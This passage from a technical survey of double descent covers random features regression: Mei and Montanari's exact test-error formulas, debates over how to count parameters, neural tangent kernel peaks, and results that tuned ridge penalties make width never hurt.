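where the last term is $d$ for a sample paired with itself and zero otherwise. The measurement noise has averaged out between different samples and survives only on the diagonal. Predictions from these inner products are exactly those of ridge regression on the hidden factors themselves, with a ridge penalty of $d$. So a fit that interpolates noisy labels in feature space amounts to a regularised fit in the space that matters. Someone who could observe the hidden factors directly and used plain least squares would have a risk of 0.25, by the isotropic formula with $g = 0.2$. The interpolator ends at 0.53 because the penalty it gets from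 the measurement noise is heavier than these data call for.

Rocks and Mehta conclude that, in general, bias falls past the threshold only if the number of input features in the data stays fixed while the number of fitted parameters grows. Plain linear regression doesn't meet this condition, because each new parameter adds an input feature. A network with a random first layer does, and in their calculations both its bias and its variance fall with width past the threshold.

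Bunea and colleagues found that interpolators need many samples when each measurement is very noisy, no matter how many times the measurement is repeated. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses a simplified version of the training data to show how much better a fit can do if it doesn't have to interpolate.

One of their examples corresponds to about 50,000 sensors that all measure the same hidden quantity of variance one, each with independent noise of variance about 505. With 500 training samples, the interpolator leaves about a quarter of the predictable variance unexplained. The best linear combination of the training vectors reaches the same accuracy with about 15 samples. Exact fitting gives the shared signal too small a weight, and correcting this pushes the predictions on the training points past their labels. The interpolator's shortfall therefore comes from requiring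 an exact fit, since another fit can extract the information from the same features.

### The objection to counting parameters

The results so far plot error against the number of features. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that this axis mixes two quantities, and that the classical U-shaped curve still appears once they are separated. They re-analysed the experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression that Belkin and colleagues had used to popularise double descent.

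Trees are the clearest case. The original experiment enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent began exactly at that switch. Both steps add parameters but affect the fit differently, and Curth and colleagues found no second descent when they varied only one of them. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier or later.

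In linear regression nobody changes the procedure by hand, but they show that the minimum-norm solution changes it automatically. For $N > n$, it gives the same predictions as a two-step method:

1. Build $n$ new features from the $N$ original ones, using the singular vectors of the data matrix and ignoring the labels.
2. Fit those $n$ features by ordinary least squares.

Each new feature adds a weight to fit until the threshold, after which the number of fitted weights stays at $n$ and further features only improve the basis. To separate the two effects, Curth and colleagues fitted a chosen number of principal components of random Fourier features on MNIST. The error was U-shaped in the number of components when they fixed the number of surplus features (the total minus the number of components). It only fell as they added features while keeping the number of components fixed. By alternating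 between the two ways of adding parameters, they could produce any number of peaks, including in models that never interpolate.

They then propose a different horizontal axis. In linear regression, the prediction at any input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. Their effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average of } \sum_i s_i(x)^2 ,$$

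taken over a chosen set of inputs. In ordinary least squares with $N < n$, averaging over the training inputs gives exactly $N$. Past the threshold, that average stays at $n$, because the prediction at each training input simply copies its own label. Averaged over test inputs, $p_{\text{eff}}$ falls as features are added, and the error plotted against it folds back into a U.

The distinction between training and test inputs may also explain why statisticians missed the second descent. Much of the older theory measured error on fresh labels at the training inputs. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that every interpolating model has the same error of $2\sigma^2$ at those inputs, because its prediction includes the old label's noise and the new label has noise of its own. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized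 Machine Learning* (Patil and Du, 2024) likewise redefines the classical degrees of freedom for new inputs.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reply that this axis removes double descent by construction, because it is defined implicitly through the test error. The isotropic model supports this. The variance of a prediction is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$, so $p_{\text{eff}}$ on test inputs is the noise term of the risk multiplied by $n/\sigma^2$. Above the threshold it equals $n/(g-1)$. With 100 samples, a model with 110 features has 1,000 effective parameters, nine times its actual number, and a model with 300 features has 50. A quantity like this describes the variance well but cannot independently explain it.

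Their alternative to parameter count depends only on the features. It is one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs, so it is high when a model can treat different inputs independently. This measure rises with the number of random Fourier features, and when they plotted test error against it, the error still descended a second time. So for models with fixed features, double descent does not depend on plotting test error against parameter count.

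The results differed for networks with a trained first layer. In the original MNIST experiment, each small network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while large networks started from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting procedure changed, so Allerbo and Schön think it may well be an artefact. On CIFAR image data, they started every network from random weights in the same way and still found double descent as the number of hidden units increased. It disappeared when they plotted the results against their own measure of complexity, because the widest networks were less complex by that measure than somewhat narrower ones. Curth and colleagues had deliberately left neural networks out of their analysis.

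Another criticism is that the peak does not depend on overparametrisation at all. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) adds pure-noise features to a regression in some experiments and pure-noise observations in others. Adding noise observations produces double descent even with fewer features than samples. The paper proposes that the common cause is shrinkage of the fitted weights, which either kind of added noise can produce, and recommends choosing the amount of shrinkage well instead of looking for the right number of features.

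For anyone choosing a width, much of this dispute is about interpretation. The designer sets the number of features, and with a fixed first layer and no ridge penalty, plotting error against that number does show a noise peak at $N = n$. The objection is still useful against a common misreading of the curve, that models far past this threshold succeed despite being more complex. In linear regression, they fit no more independent weights than a model at the threshold, and whether their error keeps falling depends on what the additional features contain.

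## Random features and the exact test error as a function of width

In a network with a frozen random first layer, each extra hidden unit adds one more random function of the same $d$ input coordinates. The network should therefore behave like the latent-factor regression above rather than the isotropic one. Mei and Montanari confirmed this with an exact formula for the test error in the proportional limit.

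### The model

The inputs $x$ are uniform on the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, so every coordinate has variance one. Each first-layer weight vector $w_i$ is a uniformly random direction of length one, independent of the data. The number $\langle w_i, x\rangle$ that enters the activation is then very nearly a standard Gaussian when $d$ is large. The target is

$$f_*(x) = \beta_0 + \langle \beta, x\rangle + f_{\mathrm{NL}}(x),$$

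where the linear part has variance $F_1^2 = \lVert\beta\rVert^2$, the nonlinear part $f_{\mathrm{NL}}$ has variance $F_*^2$, and the labels add noise of variance $\tau^2$. Ridge regression fits the $N$ output weights. As before, the risk is the test error without the noise in the new label.

Mei and Montanari average the training error over the $n$ samples and multiply the squared weights by $N\lambda/d$, so their $\lambda$ is $d/(nN)$ times the one used in earlier sections. The values of $\lambda$ below follow their convention.

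### Gaussian equivalence

Let $G$ be a standard Gaussian. Any reasonable activation splits into a constant, a straight line and a remainder,

$$\sigma(t) = \mu_0 + \mu_1 t + \sigma_\perp(t), \qquad \mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)], \quad \mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[G\,\sigma(G)],$$

and the remainder $\sigma_\perp(G)$ has mean zero, no correlation with $G$, and variance

$$\mu_*^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)^2] - \mu_0^2 - \mu_1^2 .$$

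For the ReLU, the mean is $\mu_0 = 1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. Since the ReLU keeps only the positive half of $G$, $\mathbb{E}[G\,\sigma(G)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(G)^2]$ are both half of $\mathbb{E}[G^2] = 1$. So $\mu_1^2 = 0.25$ and $\mu_*^2 \approx 0.5 - 0.159 - 0.25 = 0.091$. The ratio $\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$ is $\pi/(\pi-2)$, or about 2.75.

Gaussian equivalence says that one may replace the remainder with fresh noise. In the equivalent model, hidden unit $i$ outputs

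$$h_i = \mu_0 + \mu_1\langle w_i, x\rangle + \mu_* z_i ,$$

where the $z_i$ are standard Gaussians, independent across units and across inputs. Mei and Montanari proved that, for a linear target, ridge regression on these artificial features has the same limiting risk as ridge regression on the real ones. They also simulated the artificial model with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$, and its errors fell on the curve they had derived for ReLU features.

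This is surprising because a real hidden unit contains no noise. Its remainder is a fixed function of $\langle w_i, x\rangle$, the same projection that carries the signal. Mei and Montanari give a heuristic explanation. The correlation between the remainders of two units is of order $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2$, which is about $1/d$ because two random directions in $d$ dimensions are almost orthogonal. With $d = 100$, the correlation is about 0.01. The remainders have the right mean and variance, are uncorrelated with the linear part, and are almost uncorrelated with each other. With only on the order of $d$ samples, ridge regression cannot exploit any remaining structure.

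### How much of a linear target the features contain

The equivalent model is the latent-variable model again, with the $d$ input coordinates as the hidden factors and a feature signal-to-noise ratio of 2.75 for the ReLU. If data were unlimited, the readout would have the best possible weights, and the pooling rule would leave a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.75\,N/d}$$

of a linear target unexplained. At $N/d = 10$ this is 0.035.

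The rule assumes that the features cover all $d$ directions evenly. Random weight vectors cover some directions less well than others, which costs a little. Write $\zeta^2 = \mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$, and let $u(r)$ be the unexplained fraction when there are $r$ features per input dimension. The exact value solves

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\zeta^2 r}{1 + \zeta^2 u}} ,$$

which is a quadratic equation in $u$. The rough rule drops the term $\zeta^2 u$, and this matters less as $u$ gets smaller. For the ReLU, the exact fraction is 0.45 at $N/d = 1$, where the rough rule gives 0.27. At $N/d = 10$ the exact value is 0.039.

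With $d = 100$, one ReLU unit explains on average about 0.7% of the variance of a linear target, while a thousand units explain 96%.

Mei and Montanari define $\zeta$ as $\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$ in their introduction but as $\mu_1/\mu_*$ where they state the main results. Their formulas need the second definition, which gives $\zeta \approx 1.66$ for the ReLU. With that value, their large-sample formula gives 0.039 at $N/d = 10$, which matches the direct calculation. With the first definition, $\zeta \approx 2.75$ and the formula would give 0.014.

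### The theorem and how to evaluate it

For any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the risk converges to

$$F_1^2\,\mathcal{B} + (\tau^2 + F_*^2)\,\mathcal{V} + F_*^2 .$$

The factors $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ depend only on $N/d$, $n/d$, $\zeta$ and $\lambda/\mu_*^2$. The activation affects them only through the strengths of its linear and nonlinear parts, and the direction of $\beta$ has no effect because all directions on the sphere are equivalent.

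To get $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, one first solves two coupled equations. They come from a large random matrix with one row for each of the $N$ features and one for each of the $n$ samples. Removing a single row hardly changes the averages over the others, so the average over features determines the average over samples and vice versa. Mei and Montanari write the equations with complex numbers, but at the point where the theorem uses them both unknowns are purely imaginary. In terms of two positive real numbers $p$ and $q$ they become

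$$p = \frac{N/d}{s + q + \dfrac{\zeta^2 q}{1+\zeta^2 pq}}, \qquad q = \frac{n/d}{s + p + \dfrac{\zeta^2 p}{1+\zeta^2 pq}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{N}{d}\cdot\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\mu_*^2}.$$

Multiplying each equation by its denominator shows that both contain the same function of the product $c = pq$:

$$ps + k(c) = \frac{N}{d}, \qquad qs + k(c) = \frac{n}{d}, \qquad k(c) = c + \frac{\zeta^2 c}{1+\zeta^2 c}.$$

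Eliminating $p$ and $q$ leaves one equation in one unknown,

$$\Big(\frac{N}{d} - k(c)\Big)\Big(\frac{n}{d} - k(c)\Big) = s^2 c .$$

As $c$ grows from zero, the left side falls until $k(c)$ reaches the smaller of the two ratios, while the right side rises. They cross exactly once, and the crossing can be found by bisection in a few steps. The effective number of weights in the ridge fit is $k(c)\,d$. Without a penalty, this equals the smaller of $N$ and $n$, and $c$ solves a quadratic equation. Given $c$, $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are ratios of explicit polynomials.

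In the ridgeless limit, those polynomials simplify a good deal. Below the interpolation threshold, with $u = u(N/d)$, the risk rearranges to

$$F_*^2 + u F_1^2 + \big(\tau^2 + F_*^2 + uF_1^2\big)\frac{N}{n-N} .$$

Above it, with $u = u(n/d)$, the risk is

$$R_\infty + \big(\tau^2 + F_*^2 + uF_1^2\big)\frac{n}{N-n} ,$$

where $R_\infty$ is the limit of very large width. The fractions $N/(n-N)$ and $n/(N-n)$ are the same noise factors as in isotropic linear regression. Strictly, the theorem takes $d$ to infinity first and $\lambda$ to zero afterwards. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but did not prove, that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same limit.

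### Why bias peaks as well as variance

The bracket in these formulas explains why random features produce a peak even when the labels are clean. The isotropic model had no peak in that case because its features contained the whole target. But $N = n$ random features miss a fraction $u$ of the linear part even with a perfect readout, and the missing part acts as noise in the fit, as with the weak features above.

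Mei and Montanari count this as bias because they average the predictions over the label noise only, holding the inputs and first-layer weights fixed. Averaging over fresh inputs and weights as well would move some of it into the variance without changing the peak in the test error.

The next table gives the values of the formulas for a ReLU network with $n/d = 3$ and a linear target of variance one. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

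| $N/d$ | Missing from the features | Risk, clean labels | Risk, $\tau^2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 2.7 | 0.16 | 1.63 | 6.1 |
| 3.3 | 0.13 | 1.48 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| limit | 0 | 0.028 | 0.19 |

With clean labels, the best network below the threshold has a risk of about 0.62, and a network twice as wide as the threshold does much better. With noisy labels, the best narrow network is hardly better than predicting zero. In both cases, the wide networks have much lower risk than the best narrow one, even though they interpolate every label.

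Past the threshold, the risk falls steadily as $N$ grows, because $n/(N-n)$ shrinks and nothing else in the formula depends on $N$. But it approaches its limit slowly. At $N = 11n$, the factor $n/(N-n)$ is still 0.1. In the noisy example, this adds 0.064 to the limiting risk of 0.19, making the risk about a third higher than that of an infinitely wide network.

Mei and Montanari tested the clean-label case with $n/d = 3$ by simulating ReLU networks at several values of $d$ and averaging 20 runs at each width. They used $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, which is practically equivalent to no ridge except very close to the threshold, and $\lambda = 10^{-3}$. The simulated errors agreed closely with the theory for both values. Near $N = n$, the formula gives a risk of about 150 for the smaller ridge and about 0.58 for the larger. At $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, the curve has only a low hump, slightly to the left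 of the threshold. In their plots, a ridge tuned separately at each width removes the peak altogether.

### The wide limit and the critical signal-to-noise ratio

When $N$ is much larger than $n$ and $d$, the inner product of the feature vectors of two training inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, divided by $N$, approaches

$$\mu_0^2 + \mu_1^2\,\frac{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}{d} + \mu_*^2\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] .$$

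The nonlinear remainders remain only on the diagonal, like the measurement noise in the latent-factor model. Minimum-norm interpolation with infinitely many random features therefore makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of $d/\zeta^2$, in the convention of the earlier sections. For the ReLU, this penalty is about $0.36\,d$. Mei and Montanari call the effect self-induced regularisation.

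The same fraction $u = u(n/d)$ now measures how far this built-in penalty shrinks the fitted linear coefficients. The limiting risk is

$$R_\infty = F_*^2 + \frac{u^2F_1^2 + (1-u)^2\,\frac{d}{n}\,(\tau^2+F_*^2)}{1-(1-u)^2\,\frac{d}{n}} .$$

The first term in the numerator is signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is noise that remains in the fit. With $n/d = 3$, the shrinkage is about 14%. In the noisy example above, the infinitely wide interpolator has a risk of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for plain least squares on the raw inputs. The random nonlinear features reduce the risk here only because they add a penalty.

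Whether an additional, explicit ridge is worthwhile depends on how this built-in penalty compares with the ideal one. Let $\rho$ be the label signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{F_1^2}{\tau^2 + F_*^2},$$

which counts the nonlinear part of the target as noise. For ridge regression on isotropic inputs, the ideal penalty is $d/\rho$: the noisier the labels, the heavier it should be. An infinitely wide random features model starts from $d/\zeta^2$. If $\rho$ is below $\zeta^2$, the built-in penalty is too light and some explicit ridge lowers the risk. If $\rho$ is above $\zeta^2$, the built-in penalty is already too heavy, so any explicit ridge makes matters worse, and the best available choice is to interpolate noisy labels.

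Mei and Montanari proved that there is such a critical ratio. Their expression for it appears to depend on $n/d$, but this dependence cancels, and the critical ratio is $\zeta^2$ at every sample size. For the ReLU it is 2.75. Their plots for $n/d = 10$ fit this value: at $\rho = 5$ the risk is lowest as the ridge vanishes, and at $\rho = 0.1$ it is lowest for a positive ridge. (Their formal proposition prints the two inequalities the wrong way round. Their discussion and proof have them as given here.)

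The statement that interpolation is optimal applies only to the choice of ridge strength for a given activation. Mei and Montanari also minimised over the activation, and their result implies that every activation with $\zeta^2 \ge \rho$ reaches the same lowest risk once its ridge is tuned. Above its critical ratio, a ReLU network cannot reach that minimum because its curvature adds a penalty that cannot be removed. The ridge also matters little near the critical ratio. In the noisy example, where $\rho = 2$, the best explicit ridge improves the wide network's risk only from 0.189 to 0.186.

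### The nonlinear part of the target

In the theorem, $F_*^2$ appears wherever the label noise does, and also as a constant that remains at every width. This makes exact the earlier point that such a network can recover only the linear part. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) also lists this limitation among the known results for the proportional limit.

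Mei and Montanari illustrated this with three problems that share the linear part $x_1$, the first coordinate of the input:

- The target is $x_1$ alone, and the labels have noise of variance 0.5.
- The target is $x_1 + (x_1^2-1)/2$, and the labels are clean.
- The target is $x_1 + x_1x_2/\sqrt{2}$, and the labels are clean.

The nonlinear terms also have variance 0.5. When the test error includes the noise in new labels, the theory predicts the same error for all three. In simulations with $d = 100$ and $n = 300$, the three errors were very close at every width. The proof covers only nonlinear parts that are random functions with no preferred direction, but these simulations suggest that the prediction holds for fixed functions too.

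Misiakiewicz and Montanari analyze the case where the width $N$ and the sample size $n$ grow faster than $d$. If the smaller of the two lies well between $d^{\ell}$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, the network fits only the best polynomial approximation of degree $\ell$ to the target. With $d = 100$ there are about 5,000 independent quadratic functions of the input, so both the width and the sample size must be well above 5,000 before the network recovers the quadratic part.

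The ordinary Gaussian equivalence, which treats the remainder $\sigma_\perp$ as fresh noise, breaks down under quadratic instead of proportional scaling. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features in this regime and proves that a modified model gives the correct test error. The failure makes sense because $\sigma_\perp$ contains the unit's quadratic response to the input, which is no longer just noise once there is enough data to learn quadratic functions.

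### Lazy training of both layers

Lazy training of both layers amounts to regression on about $Nd$ features, so the peak should move from $N = n$ to the much smaller width $N \approx n/d$. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found that it does, but that a trace of the old peak can remain at $N \approx n$, in which case the test error descends three times.

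They analyse kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, which measures similarity between inputs for the linearised network. The kernel is a sum of two parts, one for each layer of weights. The test error can be expected to peak near the widths where the rank of either part on the training data stops growing. The first-layer part comes from $Nd$ features, so its rank stops growing at $Nd = n$. The second-layer part is the random features kernel, which has $N$ features, so its rank stops growing at $N = n$. With $d = 750$ and $n = 6{,}000$, for example, the rank stops growing at $N = 8$ for the first-layer part and $N = 6{,}000$ for the second.

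At the second of these widths the network already has hundreds of times more parameters than samples, and the full kernel matrix is far from singular. This is why Adlam and Pennington usually see a bump there and not a divergence. In the proportional limit, they show that the first-layer part simplifies to

$$v\left(\mu_1^2\,\frac{\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}{d} + \big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(G)^2]-\mu_1^2\big)\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]\right),$$

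where $v$ is the variance of the initial output weights and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation. The last term is another built-in ridge, equal to $v/4$ for the ReLU, and it damps the peak of the second-layer part. When they reduced $v$, the damping weakened and the bump grew until it resembled the ordinary interpolation peak. As $v$ goes to zero, their formula agrees with Mei and Montanari's.

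The network therefore remains in the linear limit even when its first layer is trained lazily. With infinite width and $v = 1/8$, training both layers still amounts to ridge regression on the raw inputs, and the built-in penalty for the ReLU rises from $0.36\,d$ to about $0.43\,d$. By the argument above, this increase lowers the critical label signal-to-noise ratio from 2.75 to about 2.3.

Adlam and Pennington's exact formula covers widths proportional to $n$, so it describes the bump near $N = n$ but not the sharp peak at $Nd \approx n$. They rely on the rank argument and simulations for the sharp peak. In kernel regression with $n = 24{,}000$, $d = 3{,}000$ and clean labels, the test error had a sharp peak near $N = 8$ and a bump near $N = 24{,}000$, where it matched the theoretical curve. They also trained ReLU networks by gradient descent, with $n = 6{,}000$ and $d = 750$. The peak and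 the bump both appeared, but at moderate widths the errors differed from those of kernel regression. The difference shrank as the networks got wider. Adlam and Pennington expected it because the kernel changes during training unless the width is much larger than the number of samples.

Part of the error at large width comes from the random function that a network with random output weights computes before training. Lazy training adds its fit to this function without erasing it. Subtracting the initial output removes this contribution, as does training two identical copies and using their scaled difference, which starts at zero. In the simulations with $n = 24{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}000$, this correction changed the error markedly.

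In most of their examples the error is lowest at infinite width, but they constructed an exception. With $n = 24{,}000$, $d = 6{,}000$, label noise of variance 4 and a specially chosen activation, the best width lies between the two peaks. At that width, the network has more parameters than samples but fewer hidden units than samples, and every wider network has a higher error.

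## Whether more width always helps once regularisation is tuned

A test-error curve drawn with the same ridge penalty at every width reflects both what the extra features contribute and how well that penalty suits each width. Tuning the penalty separately at each width isolates the contribution of the extra features. In Mei and Montanari's plots, tuning was enough to remove the peak. Later work showed that with a tuned penalty, the test error of random features regression never increases with width, whatever the target.

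### Why tuning removes the peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, began with plain regression on $N$ isotropic Gaussian features. The best penalty there is $\lambda = N\sigma^2/r^2$, the same for every number of samples. With it, the expected risk is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sigma^2}{s_k^2+\lambda},$$

where the $s_k$ are the singular values of the data matrix, with zeros added if $N$ exceeds $n$. Even near the interpolation threshold, where some $s_k$ are almost zero, no term can exceed $\sigma^2/\lambda = r^2/N$, so the whole sum stays below $r^2$, the risk of always predicting zero.

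Even a badly chosen ridge penalty lowers the peak substantially. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) shows that the risk at $N = n$ grows as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ when the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks. At that rate, a penalty 100,000 times larger should cut the peak about 316-fold. In Mei and Montanari's ReLU example, the same increase cut it about 260-fold.

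Extra features can still raise the risk after tuning removes the peak. In the earlier isotropic example with $r^2 = 9$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best ridge penalty lowers the risk at $N/n = 1.1$ from 10.8 to 2.9. But the tuned risk rises to 4.2 at $N/n = 1.5$ and 6.4 at $N/n = 3$, because adding features spreads the same signal over more of them. Any theorem showing that width helps has to keep the target fixed while features are added. Nakkiran and colleagues did this by projecting isotropic inputs onto $N$ random dimensions, and proved that the tuned error then never rises with $N$.

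### The "more is better" theorem

In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) extended this to random features of any kind. Their setting requires that the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, the target does not change with $N$, and the ridge minimises test error.

They describe a task through the kernel that the features approach at infinite width. It splits into components,

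$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \eta_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x'),$$

where the functions $\phi_i$ have mean square one and are orthogonal to each other, and the eigenvalues $\eta_i$ decrease. The target is $f_* = \sum_i v_i\phi_i$. A large $\eta_i$ means that the kernel fits component $i$ readily, and $v_i^2$ is how much of the target lies there.

Two unknowns, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, solve the equations

$$n = z + \frac{\lambda}{N\kappa}, \qquad N = z + \frac{N\kappa}{\gamma}, \qquad z = \sum_i \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_i+\gamma}.$$

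The fraction $\eta_i/(\eta_i+\gamma)$ is the share of component $i$ that the network learns on average. Components with $\eta_i$ well above $\gamma$ are almost fully learned, and those well below it are almost entirely missed. The shares add up to $z$, which cannot exceed the smaller of $N$ and $n$ and equals it when there is no ridge. Writing $q$ for the sum of the squared shares, the predicted test error, label noise included, rearranges to

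$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_i \frac{\gamma^2 v_i^2}{(\eta_i+\gamma)^2} + \frac{z-q}{N-q}\sum_i\frac{\gamma\,\eta_i v_i^2}{(\eta_i+\gamma)^2} + \sigma^2}{1-\dfrac{1}{n}\left(q+\dfrac{(z-q)^2}{N-q}\right)} .$$

The first sum is the signal lost to shrinkage. The second is the extra loss from using only $N$ features instead of the full kernel. The denominator accounts for the error added by fitting noise, including the unlearned part of the target.

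This form gives a short proof of the theorem. Fixing $\gamma$ also fixes $z$ and $q$, so the width appears only in $1/(N-q)$ and the sample size only in $1/n$. Both factors increase the error, and they shrink as $N$ and $n$ grow. With a heavier ridge, a larger network can match any $\gamma$ that a smaller one can reach. At that $\gamma$ the larger network has a lower error, provided that the kernel can learn some part of the target.

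Simon and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that the values of the $\phi_i$, and of the matching functions of the first-layer weights, can be replaced with independent Gaussians. They proved monotonicity for this formula, not directly for a network. Defilippis and colleagues later proved that the formula holds with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{N}$ in typical cases. Their proof needs a concentration condition that many nonlinear features do not satisfy, though they expect a weaker one to suffice. Their result still allows test error to rise with width by less than the approximation error.

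Some condition on the data is necessary, at least for the claim that more samples never raise the error when regularisation is tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a regression problem with non-Gaussian inputs and input-dependent noise variance in which more samples raise the error even with the best ridge penalty.

To test the formula on real images, Simon and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into things people can ride, such as horses and trucks, and things they can't, such as cats and frogs. They fitted ReLU random features to 256 of these images, at widths from 10 to 10,000 and ridges from 0.001 to 100, with 45 random draws of the features for each setting. Training and test errors closely matched the predictions, which used eigenvalues computed from 30,000 images. At the best ridge, test error fell steadily as width increased.

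Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, extended the theorem to averages of several networks. They also proved that, for a given total number of features, one wide network with a tuned ridge penalty performs better than splitting the features equally among smaller networks.

### When the best fit nearly interpolates

If a tuned ridge is never worse than none, heavy regularisation might seem the safe choice. The second result of Simon and colleagues is that on many tasks the best ridge is close to zero, and a training error anywhere near the test error is a sign of a poor fit. Since infinite width is best, they study that limit. Dividing training error by test error gives

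$$\frac{\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}{\mathcal{E}} = \Big(1-\frac{z}{n}\Big)^2 .$$

Let $\rho$ be the square root of this ratio. It is the fraction of the fit's capacity, $n$, that the ridge leaves unused.

They assume that the spectrum follows power laws, with $\eta_i = i^{-\alpha}$ and $v_i^2 = i^{-\beta}$ for all but the first few components. A larger $\beta$ puts more of the target in the components that the kernel learns first. For clean labels and large $n$, the test error relative to that of the interpolator is

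$$\frac{(1-\rho)^{-(\beta-1)}}{1+(\alpha-1)\rho}.$$

The numerator is the harm from leaving capacity unused, and the denominator is the benefit of fitting less of the unlearned remainder as if it were noise. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, stopping when the training error is 1% of the test error makes the test error 25% higher than interpolation would, and stopping when it is 25% of the test error makes the test error more than five times as high.

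With label noise, interpolation is optimal only if

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathcal{E}_0} \le \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the test error of the interpolator on clean labels. For $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the noise variance may be as large as $\mathcal{E}_0$ itself. That is a strict limit when the task is easy, because $\mathcal{E}_0$ shrinks as samples accumulate while the noise in each label does not. Simon and colleagues let the noise shrink along with $\mathcal{E}_0$ in their theorem, and defend this as the better description of the image data that they examined.

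The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, the SVHN house numbers and FashionMNIST, each fitted with the kernel of a deep convolutional network. With the original labels, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. With added label noise, test error was lowest at a clearly positive training error, as predicted. The curves of test error against fitting ratio matched the theory, which used two measured exponents and one fitted vertical scale for each dataset. The exponents were measured indirectly, from how the kernel matrix and the test error change with $n$. On artificial data with true exponents of 1.1 and 1.3, this method gave 1.13 and 1.30, while fitting lines to the computed spectrum gave 0.90 and 1.37.

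Two-layer networks may be less suited to interpolation than these convolutional kernels. For ReLU random features on two-class versions of the datasets, Ruben and colleagues report exponents that correspond to $\alpha \approx 1.33$ and $\beta \approx 1.10$ on CIFAR-10, and $\alpha \approx 1.46$ and $\beta \approx 1.41$ on MNIST. With these values, the clean-label formula gives a best training error of about 40% of the test error on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on MNIST. Interpolating would then raise test error by about 9% on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on MNIST. These figures are rough because Ruben and colleagues fitted the spectra directly.

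### How many features are enough

A guarantee that width never hurts leaves open whether it helps enough to pay for. The formula of Simon and colleagues gives a simple answer when there is no ridge and $N$ exceeds $n$: the only part of the test error that depends on width is

$$\frac{n}{N-n}\left(\sum_i\frac{\gamma}{\eta_i+\gamma}\,v_i^2+\sigma^2\right),$$

with $\gamma$ fixed by $n$. This extends the ridgeless random-features formula above to any kernel and target, and the gain that remains past the peak again shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

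With a tuned ridge and noisy labels, most of the benefit can arrive well before the interpolation threshold. Defilippis and colleagues work out the smallest width at which the risk falls as fast with $n$ as at infinite width, up to a constant factor. They use the same power law for the eigenvalues and write the target's exponent as $\beta = 1+2\alpha r$, so a larger $r$ means an easier target. For $r$ between one half and one, the smallest sufficient width is of order

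$$n^{\,1-\alpha/(2\alpha r+1)},$$

and the risk falls as $n^{-2\alpha r/(2\alpha r+1)}$.

The case $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 4$ has $r = 3/4$, so the sufficient width is of order $\sqrt{n}$. An earlier upper bound by Rudi and Rosasco was of order $n^{5/8}$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 samples this means 100 features instead of 316. The table gives values of the full formula for this case with label noise of variance 1. The target's own variance is about 1.08, and the risk excludes the noise in new labels.

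| Width $N$ | Risk, best ridge | Risk, no ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0013 | infinite |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 1.1 |
| limit | 0.0013 | 1.0 |

At 100 features, the tuned risk is about 80% above its limit, so the constant factor matters. At 1,000 features it is within 8% of the limit, even with only a tenth as many features as samples. The tuned risk does not peak at $N = n$. Without a ridge, the risk after the second descent remains far above its first minimum, because the noise is far larger than the interpolator's error on clean labels, which is about $6\times10^{-12}$.

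With clean labels, the exponents of Defilippis and colleagues imply that, for the same kernel and target, the width must instead be of order $n^2$ to match the infinitely wide network's rate. That network's error is so small that even a slight defect in a finite set of features is significant by comparison. When labels are noisy, the error from noise outweighs such defects, so the gain from width saturates early.

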